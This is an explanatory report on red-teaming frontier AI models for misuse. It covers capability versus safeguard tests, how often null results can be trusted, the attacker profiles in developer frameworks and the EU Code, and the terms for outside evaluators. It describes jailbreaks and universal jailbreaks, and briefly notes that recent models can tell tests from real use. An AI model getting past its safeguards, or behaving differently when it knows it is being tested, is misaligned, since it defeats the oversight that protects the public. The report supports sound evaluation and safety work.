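# Red-Teaming Frontier AI Models for Misuse: Using Independent Experts and Correcting for How They Differ from Real Attackers

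## What a misuse red team tests and whom it stands in for

Red-teaming an AI model for misuse means asking people, called the red team, to try to get the model to help with something seriously harmful. The developer uses the results to judge what a real attacker could do with the same model. Some red team members are company staff, and others are independent external evaluators, who do not depend on the developer and are free to reach their own conclusions. They stand in for a threat actor, a person or group whom testers describe by skill, money, time and access. The harms at issue are mostly biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review to which more than 100 experts contributed, most developers' published safety frameworks concentrate on these harms and on AI systems acting on their own.

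A misuse red team stands in for the attackers a developer is worried about. The developer wants to know what malicious strangers will manage to do with a model, but can only observe cooperative testers. The testers can't build a real weapon either, so they often work on a proxy task, which is a harmless substitute for the dangerous one. Someone then has to infer from law-abiding people doing a safe exercise what a real attacker could do, such as an angry chemist with six months to work and no supervisor. Testers and attackers differ in skill, patience and motive, among other things, and draft guidance from the US government, NIST AI 800-1, covers ways to reduce these differences.

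Red-teaming also has a wider meaning in AI. The US executive order of 2023 defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which covers discriminatory outputs and malfunctions as well as misuse. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*, quote that definition and list bias, legal errors and overconfident medical answers among what outside testers may look for. Testers can check for biased hiring advice without having an attacker in mind, but a misuse red team must have one in mind. Ahmad and colleagues suggest starting each area of testing by asking "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?", and a misuse test means little until the last part is answered.

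### Capability tests and safeguard tests

A developer can ask a red team to run two different kinds of test. A capability test measures how much a model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards. A safeguard test measures how much effort it takes to get harmful help despite the safeguards, which are the technical and access measures meant to prevent it. Typical safeguards are training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, monitoring for suspicious use and closing accounts.

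For a capability test, the testers ideally get a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training or filters, so that refusals do not hide its abilities. They then use prompting, tools or further training to draw out the most the model can do, a process called elicitation. Their final aim is to measure uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success over what other available tools already give. A model that accurately recites a textbook may give no uplift, since the attacker could have read the textbook. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticises the field for turning red-team findings into scores without asking how much the systems add to the resources people already have. In one capability test, scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop protocols for biological experiments.

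In a safeguard test, testers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help its safeguards should block. The most serious kind is a universal jailbreak, which works for nearly any request. The natural measure of safeguards is how long an attacker must spend getting past them to have a given number of requests answered. Ahmad and colleagues describe an early example of safeguard testing, on OpenAI's image generator DALL-E. Outside testers found a category of requests that got past the defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened those defences before deploying the system.

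A model's refusal is the result in a safeguard test, but it spoils a capability test because the testers learn nothing about what the model knows. If a tester tries a public chatbot for a week, gets only refusals and reports that the model cannot help with chemical weapons, they have run a safeguard test and written it up as a capability test. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and treat a frightening answer from a helpful-only model as evidence about the filters on the public version. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) recommends reading safety evaluations the way scientists read a paper in a journal club, by asking what the experimenters measured and which claims that supports.

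The choice of which model version to test can affect the results. Ahmad and colleagues point out that models that have not yet gone through post-training, the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant, tend to be harder to use and less helpful. Testing such a model can therefore miss some abilities. A pre-release version with all its filters in place may still lack the account enforcement and detection that an attacker would meet after launch, so testers may find it easier to beat than the finished product.

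Developers commonly plan to run the tests in sequence. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and Bengio and colleagues report that such frameworks commonly require a capability evaluation before any mitigation. After mitigation comes an analysis of the remaining risk or a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also distinguishes capability assessments from mitigation assessments and sees a use for outsiders in both. Testing capabilities first makes sense because they determine how much depends on the safeguards. If a model can't provide anything dangerous, it matters little how easily someone gets past its filters.

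### What a success proves and what a failure leaves open

If a red team can repeatedly get a model to produce a correct and detailed answer that its safeguards should have blocked, that leaves little doubt that the model can do this and that the safeguards can fail. When a team tries for three weeks without success, the developer learns only that these testers did not manage it with the access and time they had, and other people still might.

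Bengio and colleagues warn against concluding that risk is low when a red team finds nothing, because red teams often miss flaws, especially when their access or resources are limited. Results also depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many rounds of attack they run and which tools the model can use. Recent models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, another reason a red team might miss a dangerous ability.

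Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, puts numbers on the problem. Take two hypotheses about a model, that its risk is elevated and that its risk is acceptable. Let q₁ be the chance that a given red-team procedure turns up harm if the risk is elevated, and q₀ the chance that it turns up harm if the risk is acceptable. When n independent runs of the procedure all come back empty, an evaluator should multiply the odds that the risk is elevated by

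((1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀))ⁿ

A factor near 1 barely changes the odds that the model is dangerous. Kaur illustrates this with made-up figures. If a team would expose a dangerous model nine times in ten and flag an acceptable one only one time in ten, a single failed campaign cuts those odds ninefold. If the team would instead flag an acceptable model 85 percent of the time, the same failure cuts them only by a third. Testers therefore need to rarely flag acceptable models, as well as be good at breaking dangerous ones.

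To learn q₁, the developer has to run the same procedure on a reference model known to have the dangerous ability. Laboratories routinely build such models, according to Kaur, but almost none report how often their testers succeed against them. The number of attempts, n, is also easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, adjusting each one to the last reply, has made one attempt. A second attempt requires a different operator who starts with nothing carried over from the first.

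The arithmetic is simpler for a fixed list of prompts. If a fraction p of prompts would produce a harmful output, the chance that n independent prompts produce none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table gives Kaur's figures for the chance that a model that produces harmful output still gets a clean result. The 520-prompt column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used public list of harmful requests, and 2,100 is the size of the largest of the eight test suites in Kaur's review.

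| True rate of harmful output | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |

If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, that is good evidence against a failure rate of one in a hundred but almost no evidence against one in ten thousand. For the rarer rates, the developer can claim only an upper bound of about one failure in 174 prompts, with 95 percent confidence. Nobody knows which failure rate applies to help with weapons, since the base rates are contested and largely unmeasured. Attackers also don't choose prompts at random. One who finds a universal jailbreak can raise their success rate from near zero to near 100 percent in an afternoon, with no change to the model.

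The asymmetry has limits, and Kaur argues against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. When a harm would be common if it existed at all, finding no harmful outputs is informative. At a rate of one in a hundred, 520 clean prompts carry 1.4 times as much evidence as one observed harmful output. The asymmetry is greatest for rare harms and for the question of whether a model can do something at all. On that question, a reproduced success multiplies the odds by 1/ε, where ε is the chance of a false positive, so even a 5 percent chance of a false positive gives a twentyfold increase. A failure barely changes the odds, however many prompts the testers sent.

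In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because testing before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They acted on this finding even though it is much weaker than showing that the models would help.

A red team's success shows only what the testers achieved, not that an attacker could complete the remaining steps to harm. Anthropic (2023), in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, observed that causing harm often requires combining many accurate pieces of information, which is different from getting one harmful-sounding output. A test of isolated questions can show that the model gives alarming answers, but not whether an attacker could use those answers to cause harm.

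### Origins of the practice

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the name "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussians and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, ran simulations for the government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. Computer security adopted the idea in the 1970s, when government and industry paid "tiger teams" to break into shared computers. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using red teams to assess the security of classified systems.

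Security specialists distinguish red-teaming from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for vulnerabilities in a system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer et al., 2024) describes red-teaming in computer security as modelling an adversary and mapping vulnerabilities from that adversary's point of view. The AI field adopted the term early but was slow to apply it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) called red-teaming of AI technologies "generally beneficial" and asked how far the skills of attacking AI systems overlap with the skills of building them.

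The expert rounds at AI laboratories date from 2022 and 2023 and tested models far weaker than today's. OpenAI has used outside testers since it launched DALL-E 2 in 2022. According to the company's own account, quoted by the blogger miclchen in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, it began recruiting experts to probe its language model GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before release. The priority areas included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's capacity to act autonomously.

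Anthropic had earlier used crowdworkers, but in 2023 it described a narrower and more demanding project. Over six months, it spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing what its model would reveal about biological weapons. The team first defined which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be. The experts used a secure interface without the public product's monitoring and enforcement, but they still had to learn to jailbreak the model, so the project tested both its capabilities and its refusals. They found that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, infrequently in most areas and more often in some. Anthropic thought the added danger compared with internet access alone was probably small at the time but growing fairly fast. It had not yet compared the model directly with a search engine,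 which it called an important experiment.

Outside testing before release used to be rare. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, written around the time of Google's Gemini 1.5, found only one recent public case. Johnson (2026) reports in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that by late 2026 the leading companies regularly bring in outsiders, and that California and dozens of countries want to make audits by AI evaluators mandatory. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors" with access to some internal models and employees. Several researchers told NPR, for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), or wrote publicly that this arrangement falls short of what the company had promised.

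### False reassurance and false alarm

A red team can lead the people who commissioned it to think a model is safer or more dangerous than it is. Testers give false reassurance when they fail where a real attacker would succeed. For example, five contractors might spend two weeks on a model's filters and find no way through, and the developer might then release the model, only for a patient group to get past the filters in its third month of trying. Testers can also raise a false alarm by succeeding in a way that means little for the attacker they represent. An experienced virologist might get an accurate answer from a helpful-only model and rate the answer as dangerous, even though a novice would not have known what to ask and another virologist could have found it in a library.

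## Deciding which attacker the test represents

Before choosing testers, a developer has to decide which attackers they will represent. Many companies start from a rule for their customers, such as a ban on using the model for cyberattacks. Such a rule only sets out what users may do, so a red team can't test it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) gives a five-step procedure for turning the rule into something testable. The institute, a government body, based the steps on its experience testing frontier models before and after release.

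### Turning a usage rule into a safeguard requirement

The developer first states what its safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests rewriting a sentence from a usage policy, safety framework or public commitment as a requirement. In its example, the rule that "users are not allowed to use the model to perform malicious cyber attacks" becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from being able to do so. An attack carried out with the model then counts as a failure of the developer's safeguards as well as a breach of the rule by the customer.

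The rewritten sentence is still too broad to test. "Users" could mean a teenager or a military hacking unit, and safeguards that stop the teenager may barely slow the unit. The institute therefore recommends naming the threat actors the developer has in mind and stating any assumptions about them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) similarly recommends that developers state which tools, skills and resources a cyberattack requires, and how capable the attackers are. They range from novices to advanced persistent threat groups, which are skilled teams, often backed by a state, that can work inside a target's network for months.

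*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works through this step for an imaginary developer. Capability tests have already shown that the model would give meaningful help if it had no safeguards. Experts then narrow a broad category, such as cyber offence, to one pathway, such as writing a computer virus. The developer also converts its verbal risk levels into a numerical threshold, T, which is the maximum expected harm it will accept. It could measure this harm in deaths per year or in financial damage.

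The attacker in the example is a "novice", an individual with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A "misuse attempt" is a novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm through the chosen pathway. The worry that AI might help someone do something terrible is now a claim that people can check: with its safeguards in place, the model will not add more than T to the expected harm, and it could exceed T only through novices' attempts along this pathway.

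The figures in the definition affect how the developer runs the test. For example, the budget determines which jailbreaks count as available to the attacker. In Clymer and colleagues' paper, the developer buys jailbreaks on black markets if a novice might be able to afford them, and gives its red team similar resources to look for them. The two weeks are a minimum, and a real attempt may take months. The developer relies on having about a month to fix a problem after noticing it, so the argument doesn't cover attacks that could take only a few days, which Clymer and colleagues leave to future work.

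Choosing novices also commits the developer to claiming that the model can't push risk above the threshold except by helping novices along the chosen pathway. The safety case bases this claim on experts' reading of the capability tests. If a small team of trained chemists would also benefit, the argument fails, even if the red team never gets past the safeguards.

When a category has many routes to harm, no set of test requests can cover them all. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing harmful tasks that are especially easy or especially close to innocent work. If people can't jailbreak the model for those, they probably can't do it for the harder tasks either. The developer should back up its choice of tasks with experiments or expert judgement.

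### The other four steps

After stating the requirement, the developer lists its safeguards. The AI Security Institute sorts them into three groups. System safeguards stop a person who has access to the model from getting harmful help, access safeguards keep threat actors from using the model at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two working over time. The procedure doesn't cover measures against theft of the model. The attacker profile matters even at this stage, because an identity check may keep a banned individual from opening another account, but an organisation can use the names of ten employees.

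The third step is to document evidence that the safeguards are sufficient. The evidence can include red-team results for the whole system or individual parts, tests on existing sets of harmful requests, and automated attacks. The institute recommends that third parties gather some of this evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. In the fourth step, the developer plans regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks can weaken safeguards that were adequate at launch.

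Finally, the developer combines the evidence and the plan into a written justification that the safeguards meet the requirement and will keep meeting it. The institute sees value in showing this justification to outside reviewers and publishing it, with redactions if needed. *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* comes with a template of questions for developers to answer. If the requirement doesn't specify an attacker, the reviewers can't judge whether the red team was strong enough.

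### Published attacker profiles

The leading developers name attackers in their safety frameworks, but less specifically than Clymer and colleagues do. OpenAI has two such frameworks. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own standard, and *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that OpenAI would revise it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. Anthropic has version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, and Google has version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, which covers Google DeepMind's models.

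The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also contains a detailed profile, called "non-state external threats". The Code defines this group for protecting model weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model), not for misuse tests.

| Profile | Skill | Money | Time | Team size | Harm concerned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues: "novice" | Little or no relevant experience | Under $30,000 | Over two weeks per attempt | One person | Large-scale harm through a chosen pathway |
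| OpenAI: "novice" | Basic relevant technical background | Not given | Not given | Not given | Known biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI: expert | Expert | Not given | Not given | Not given | Highly dangerous new biological or chemical threats |
| OpenAI: "small organizations" | Not given | Not given | Not given | Small organisation | Cyberattacks at larger scale |
| Anthropic: basic technical background | For example, an undergraduate science or engineering degree | Not given | Not given | Individuals or groups | Existing types of chemical or biological weapon |
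| Anthropic: well-resourced team | For example, support from recent PhDs from top programmes | For example, millions of dollars | Not given | A team, number not given | New chemical or biological weapons |
| Google: "low to medium resourced actors" | Not given | Low to medium, no figure | Not given | Not given | Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack |
| EU Code: "non-state external threats" | Professional | Up to €1 million | Several months | About ten people | Theft of model weights |

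Clymer and colleagues' novice is the only misuse attacker in the table with an entry in every column. Someone commissioning a test based on one of the company frameworks would have to supply most of the numbers themselves. The Code's numbers may not fit, because they describe ten professionals with a million euros. That is a sensible model of a group breaking into a company's network, but the person asking a chatbot about pathogens may be nothing like them. Google expects low to medium resourced actors to gain the most from a model's help with weapons, but considers the same people unlikely to be capable of a serious attempt to steal the model.

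People also use the word "novice" differently. OpenAI means anyone with a basic relevant technical background, which would include many biology graduates, while Clymer and colleagues mean someone with almost no background. If a developer recruits testers with almost no background and they fail, biology graduates might still succeed.

Both definitions cover knowledge of the subject but not skill at jailbreaking. A professional hacker who has never studied biology counts as a novice in biological weapons. A useful profile therefore has to describe the attacker's ability to get past safeguards separately from their ability to use the answers.

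For cyberattacks, the frameworks describe the attacker in less detail. Google bases its threshold on potential harm and does not specify an attacker. OpenAI's highest cyber tier covers models that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. An attacker using such a model needs much less technical skill, but still has to get access to the model and past its safeguards.

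Attacker profiles also change between versions of a policy. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to better match the threat the company had in mind. A red-team result from before the change may apply to a slightly different attacker than the one in the current policy.

### Novices or experts

A state weapons programme can already do many things that an angry individual can't, so the value of a model's help depends on who receives it. Under OpenAI's criteria for which dangers to track, a harm counts as "net new" if it would not be possible with existing tools and without frontier AI "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost". An outcome can therefore be new for a novice even if experts achieved it decades ago.

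The main argument for testing with novices in mind is that they have the most to gain from a model's help, and that people with a basic science education far outnumber weapons specialists. Novices are also easier to represent in a safeguard test, because a developer can hire testers who are clearly better at jailbreaking than novices are.

Experts start much closer to success. A little advice that would be useless to a novice might solve the one problem holding up a competent team. OpenAI places "minor uplift" to experts in its lowest tier for these weapons, and expert help reaches the highest tier only when the model would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. Anthropic describes the danger at this level as a model that a well-resourced team could use to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. A test with undergraduates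 would not detect this change in what the most capable attackers can do.

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry cover stronger attackers for some AI capabilities than for others. For existing types of weapon, a developer should make a strong case that its model will not make individuals and relatively small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophe. For new weapons, even well-staffed and well-funded attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. For AI that can automate the work of top research teams, the case has to cover users backed by leading states. A developer with a highly capable model may therefore need several tests, each representing a different attacker.

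The choice of attacker affects capability tests and safeguard tests differently. In a safeguard test, testers who are more skilled than the attacker will probably get through sooner, so the result is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. In a capability test, expert testers can cause either error. They may raise a false alarm by asking questions a novice would not think of, or dismiss an explanation as common knowledge when a novice would have needed it. Testers who represent novices in a capability test must actually be novices, and jailbreaking skill does not make up for having the wrong background.

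### Matching the attacker's elicitation skill

Under Appendix 3.2 of the EU Code, evaluators must at least match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors relevant to the risk scenario. Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 cover the evaluators' qualifications and independence. The matching rule makes sense because weaker testers would give false reassurance, but it is unclear how a developer could show that it had complied. It would have to identify the relevant attackers, estimate their skill at elicitation and compare it with the testers' skill, without being able to give real attackers the same test.

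Clymer and colleagues come close to an answer, although they were writing about safeguard tests. The developer they describe argues that its testers must be better than the novices, without measuring the novices' ability, and supports this with facts about how it set up the test. It hires people with a record of getting past safeguards and pays them large sums for success. None of them has a stake in failing, such as shares in the company, and they have at least as much money and information as a novice would. Outside of routine patching, the developer does not train the safeguards on the testers' attempts, so the safeguards don't become unusually good at stopping these people.

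This argument is reasonable when the attacker is a novice, because the difference in skill is large. It is much weaker for Anthropic's well-resourced team, whose members may be as good as any tester and able to spend longer on the task. The argument also relies on comparing individuals, but attackers can share what they find. As Clymer and colleagues point out, someone with no wish to cause harm may discover a universal jailbreak and post it online, where a novice can copy it. The novice can then elicit as much from the model as the best method they can find online allows. A red team that outperformed every novice before launch may no longer outperform them a month later.

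A comparison with people whose results the developer can see would be easier to check. Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding potential jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The company can count what each side finds, and the participants are a large group with a reason to try hard, though they are not criminals.

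Developers acknowledge that attackers may get more out of a model than their own testers do. Google warns that others may put significantly more effort into elicitation than it puts into assessing risk, and concludes that its evaluations need to be conservative. OpenAI treats the result of a one-time elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from a model. These precautions are sensible, but they don't show that the testers matched any particular attacker. For now, a developer can make a good case that it has met Appendix 3.2 for novices, but will struggle to make one for expert teams.

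### Vague and mismatched attackers

A safeguard requirement can specify the harm to prevent without specifying the attacker. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the safeguards must "robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in well-defended critical systems or to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets. The post does not specify how skilled or well funded these actors are, or how long they will keep trying.

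This makes the test results hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's rate may be enough to stop someone who tries once and gives up. But if each attempt independently had an 8.5 percent chance of avoiding a refusal, someone who tried thirty times would have about a 93 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Astra also has classifiers, account monitoring and restricted access to its most advanced cyber abilities. Still, the refusal rate alone isn't enough to judge whether the safeguards are good enough until someone decides which of these people they are meant to stop.

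Leaving the attacker vague also lets the developer interpret any result in its favor. If the red team succeeds, the developer can reply that real attackers are less skilled, and if it fails, the developer can present the failure as evidence about attackers in general. Naming the attacker before testing prevents both.

A test can also represent a clearly defined attacker who is not the one in the claim. According to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the standard behind its current protections against chemical and biological weapons mainly concerns attackers with "relatively modest resources and expertise". For models that could help develop new weapons, Anthropic plans protections at least as strong as these, extended to more kinds of request. It recommends a higher standard for the industry but does not commit to meeting it alone. If a red team modelled on modest attackers fails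 to break these protections, the result supports the claim about existing weapons but provides little evidence about an attacking team with millions of dollars, for which the developer would need a new test.

Developers can't solve this by always testing against the strongest possible attacker. A team of ten professionals would probably get past safeguards that would stop nearly every novice, and the developer might then restrict a useful model because of attackers who gain little from using it. Clymer and colleagues caution that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

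## Choosing outside testers and agreeing on their access

Once a developer has decided which attacker to represent, it needs people to play the part. Its own staff are the easiest to use, since they already know the model and the company can show them anything without a new contract. Ahmad and colleagues see a role for internal teams in the early planning of a campaign and in tests that outsiders can't join for legal or intellectual-property reasons. Insiders also usually choose the first areas to test, because they see the early results before anyone else.

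### What outsiders add

An AI company may employ a few biologists, but probably not a specialist in every route to a weapon. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how, for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, the company gave a panel of outside specialists a helpful-only model and asked them to try their own biological scenarios from beginning to end. The specialists then rated how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. An employee without laboratory experience could have collected the same answers from the model, but would have struggled to judge whether a missing step mattered.

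Outsiders also try things that insiders don't think of. People who built a filter are likely to start by testing what they designed it to catch. When outside testers tried the speech features of OpenAI's GPT-4o, they found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Ahmad and colleagues consider human testers especially valuable for new abilities such as speech, because nobody has enough experience with them yet to know what a benchmark should measure.

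Employees also have a stake in the result, because they may own shares in the company or have spent a year working towards the launch. OpenAI says it brings in other people partly to protect against "self-confirmation". A tester who gains nothing from the launch has less reason to stop looking if the first week turns up nothing worrying.

Finally, outsiders can give the public a reason to trust the result. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all of its safety evidence, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators can examine that evidence privately and tell the public what they concluded. This only works if people believe the evaluators could have reached an unfavourable conclusion and said so.

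Few outsiders offer all of these advantages. A virologist hired for two weeks knows the subject but may not know how to jailbreak a model. A security firm that gets most of its income from the developer may be excellent at attacking the model, but the public has less reason to trust its report. The developer therefore needs to know what it lacks before it recruits anyone.

Outsiders can sometimes help by reviewing tests that the developer runs. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious person could train it to be dangerously capable in biology or cyber offence. The experiments needed equipment and skills that are rare outside the largest AI companies, so OpenAI ran them itself and had outsiders review the methods and results over several weeks. It changed the training process in response, and published which recommendations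 it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. Such reviewers can find weaknesses in an experiment, but they are less likely to discover a danger that the experiment could not have revealed.

### Who counts as independent under the EU Code

For its signatories, the EU's Code of Practice defines an "independent external" evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer or its subsidiaries and associates. The evaluator must also be free from the developer's control when reaching conclusions and making recommendations. Anthropic uses a similar standard for its own evaluators and specifies that they shouldn't hold equity in the company.

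Payment can make it harder for an evaluator to stay independent. A fee for one project doesn't necessarily make an organisation dependent on the developer, but an evaluator with only one large customer has an obvious reason to keep that customer happy. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. Some assessors decline the money, which removes one source of doubt about their independence, but they still need the developer to invite them back if they want to test the next model.

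Under Appendix 3.5, independent external evaluators also need skill and experience in evaluating models, significant expertise in the risk, and suitable information security. They must agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need to see.

Appendix 3.4 applies to evaluation teams generally, inside or outside the company, and asks them to combine technical skill with knowledge of the subject. It gives three examples of suitable qualifications:

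- a PhD, recognised peer-reviewed publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience
- having designed a peer-reviewed or widely used method for evaluating the risk in question
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or comparable experience if the field is new.

These are reasonable signs of expertise, but none of them shows that someone can think like an attacker. A professor with many publications might never have got past a filter, so a developer that recruits only by credentials could satisfy the appendix and still end up with a weak safeguard test. A gifted jailbreaker with no degree would have to qualify through experience.

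The Code allows a developer to go without external evaluators in two situations. The first is when the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model. The second is when the developer has looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but has failed to appoint any. In the second situation, the developer must account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

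The exemption for a failed search is necessary because qualified people may be unavailable. But it also gives developers an incentive to offer poor terms, such as little time and no right to publish, because fewer testers will accept them. Reviewers should therefore ask what terms the developer offered, as well as how long it advertised.

### Objections to outside testing

The most immediate worry is theft. An unreleased model is valuable, and a criminal would find a helpful-only version more useful than the public product. But testers rarely need a copy of the model, because they can send requests to it on the developer's servers or work on the developer's premises using its computers. Evaluators can also protect what they learn. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, sorts sensitive information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation,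 and limits who knows what. Each additional person with access could still leak something, and a developer should weigh that risk against what the test could reveal.

Testing can also produce dangerous information. If a capability test succeeds, the transcript may be too dangerous to publish, but the conclusion can still be published. An experienced specialist may learn little new from the transcript. The evaluator's questions can also be hazardous, because a good set of questions about weapons shows which steps matter. In that case, the evaluator has reason to keep them from the developer.

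MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes cryptographic methods that let an evaluator test a model without showing the prompts to the company that owns it. Researchers have applied secure computation to a confidential biosecurity benchmark, and the computation itself took just over a minute. Google DeepMind staff expect such guarantees to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. The approach suits a fixed set of questions, but it is less clear how it would work for an expert who improvises for three weeks and needs the developer's help when something breaks.

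Developers also worry about commercial secrets. A tester may learn when a product will launch, how its filters work or what the company's next model can do. Developers usually ask testers to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which protects the company reasonably well but may prevent readers of the report from seeing the evidence behind a conclusion.

Early access can give testers an advantage. Someone who knows about a powerful model a month before everyone else could trade shares or adapt a product to it. Excerpts from OpenAI's standard contract rule out commercial use of the work in publications, and its November 2026 protocols for assessors embedded in the company cover conflicts of interest and cool-off periods. Such rules can't remove every advantage, because an organisation that regularly sees models early will learn how to test them before its competitors do, which makes it a natural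 choice the next time.

The cost of testing also affects the results. In one cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). An evaluator that can afford only the smaller budget may underestimate the danger. Developers can pay for the computing power, as OpenAI often does, but that gives them influence over how thorough the test can be.

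Qualified testers are scarce, particularly those who understand both pathogens and language models. A team can split the work between a biologist who judges the answers and someone else who tries to get them out of the model. The Code calls for both kinds of expertise in the team as a whole, not in each member. Smaller teams will still have to choose which models to test, and several companies may want the same specialists in the same month.

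Governments hold some knowledge that private testers cannot get. Judging whether a model's answer about a weapon reveals something important may require classified information, and a university chemist could miss a detail that a weapons specialist would recognise at once. Developers can therefore invite government institutes to test their models, either alongside private evaluators or instead of them. But officials may be unable to explain their judgement, so a developer could receive a warning without the evidence it needs to check the warning or fix the problem.

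### The terms of a test

Most of these replies depend on what the developer and the testers agree on before the test starts. If the agreement is vague, the testers may discover midway through the test that they have the wrong model, or afterward that they can't publish their findings.

#### Model versions and information

Which version of the model testers need depends on the question they are trying to answer. Ahmad and colleagues compare four options, from an early model without safeguards to the launched product. Testing an early version can show the developer what it will have to protect against, but the findings may be obsolete by the time training ends. With a partially safeguarded version, testers can examine refusals while there is still time to improve them. Testing the launched product is the most realistic test of the safeguards, but the public is already using it by then.

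A developer concerned about misuse will usually need to give outside testers at least two versions of the model, a helpful-only version and the configuration it intends to launch. OpenAI reports that outside organisations have tested its models in biology and cybersecurity with and without safeguards. The Code's appendix on resources also covers access to versions with the fewest safety measures. Producing a helpful-only model takes separate technical work, so the developer has to plan for it before the testers arrive.

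The parties must also decide how much to tell the testers about the safeguards. An ordinary attacker won't have a diagram of the filters, but giving testers one keeps them from spending three weeks of a four-week test discovering what a patient attacker would learn over six months. If informed testers still fail, that is more reassuring than a failure by testers who were guessing, but if they succeed, the developer needs to ask how much the inside information helped.

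Testers may also need instructions for using the model. OpenAI advises evaluators on how to get the best performance from its models. It asks those measuring capabilities to run at least one baseline in Codex, its software for letting a model use tools and work through long tasks. This makes evaluators less likely to get a poor result because of a poor setup. They should be free to go beyond the advice, since attackers won't limit themselves to it.

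Ahmad and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what instructions testers will get, which interface they will use and how they will report results. Testers looking for unknown risks may get open-ended instructions, while those representing a particular attacker get a defined threat. An API makes it easy to send many prompts, and the consumer product shows what an ordinary user would experience. Testers usually record the prompts and answers, the type of problem, how serious it seems and why they think so, which lets the developer reproduce their findings.

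#### Budget and time

A model that works on a task for hours can use a lot of computing power, and testers often have to repeat runs because a tool failed or the instructions were unclear. Appendix 3.4 calls for developers to provide enough computing budget for long runs, parallel runs and repeats, along with enough staff and engineering support. If an agreement specifies only the number of days, a team could spend most of them waiting for these resources.

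Under the Code, at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods. Testers need to design the tests, get them working, run them and analyse the results in that time, so a week spent waiting for passwords would leave only three for the work.

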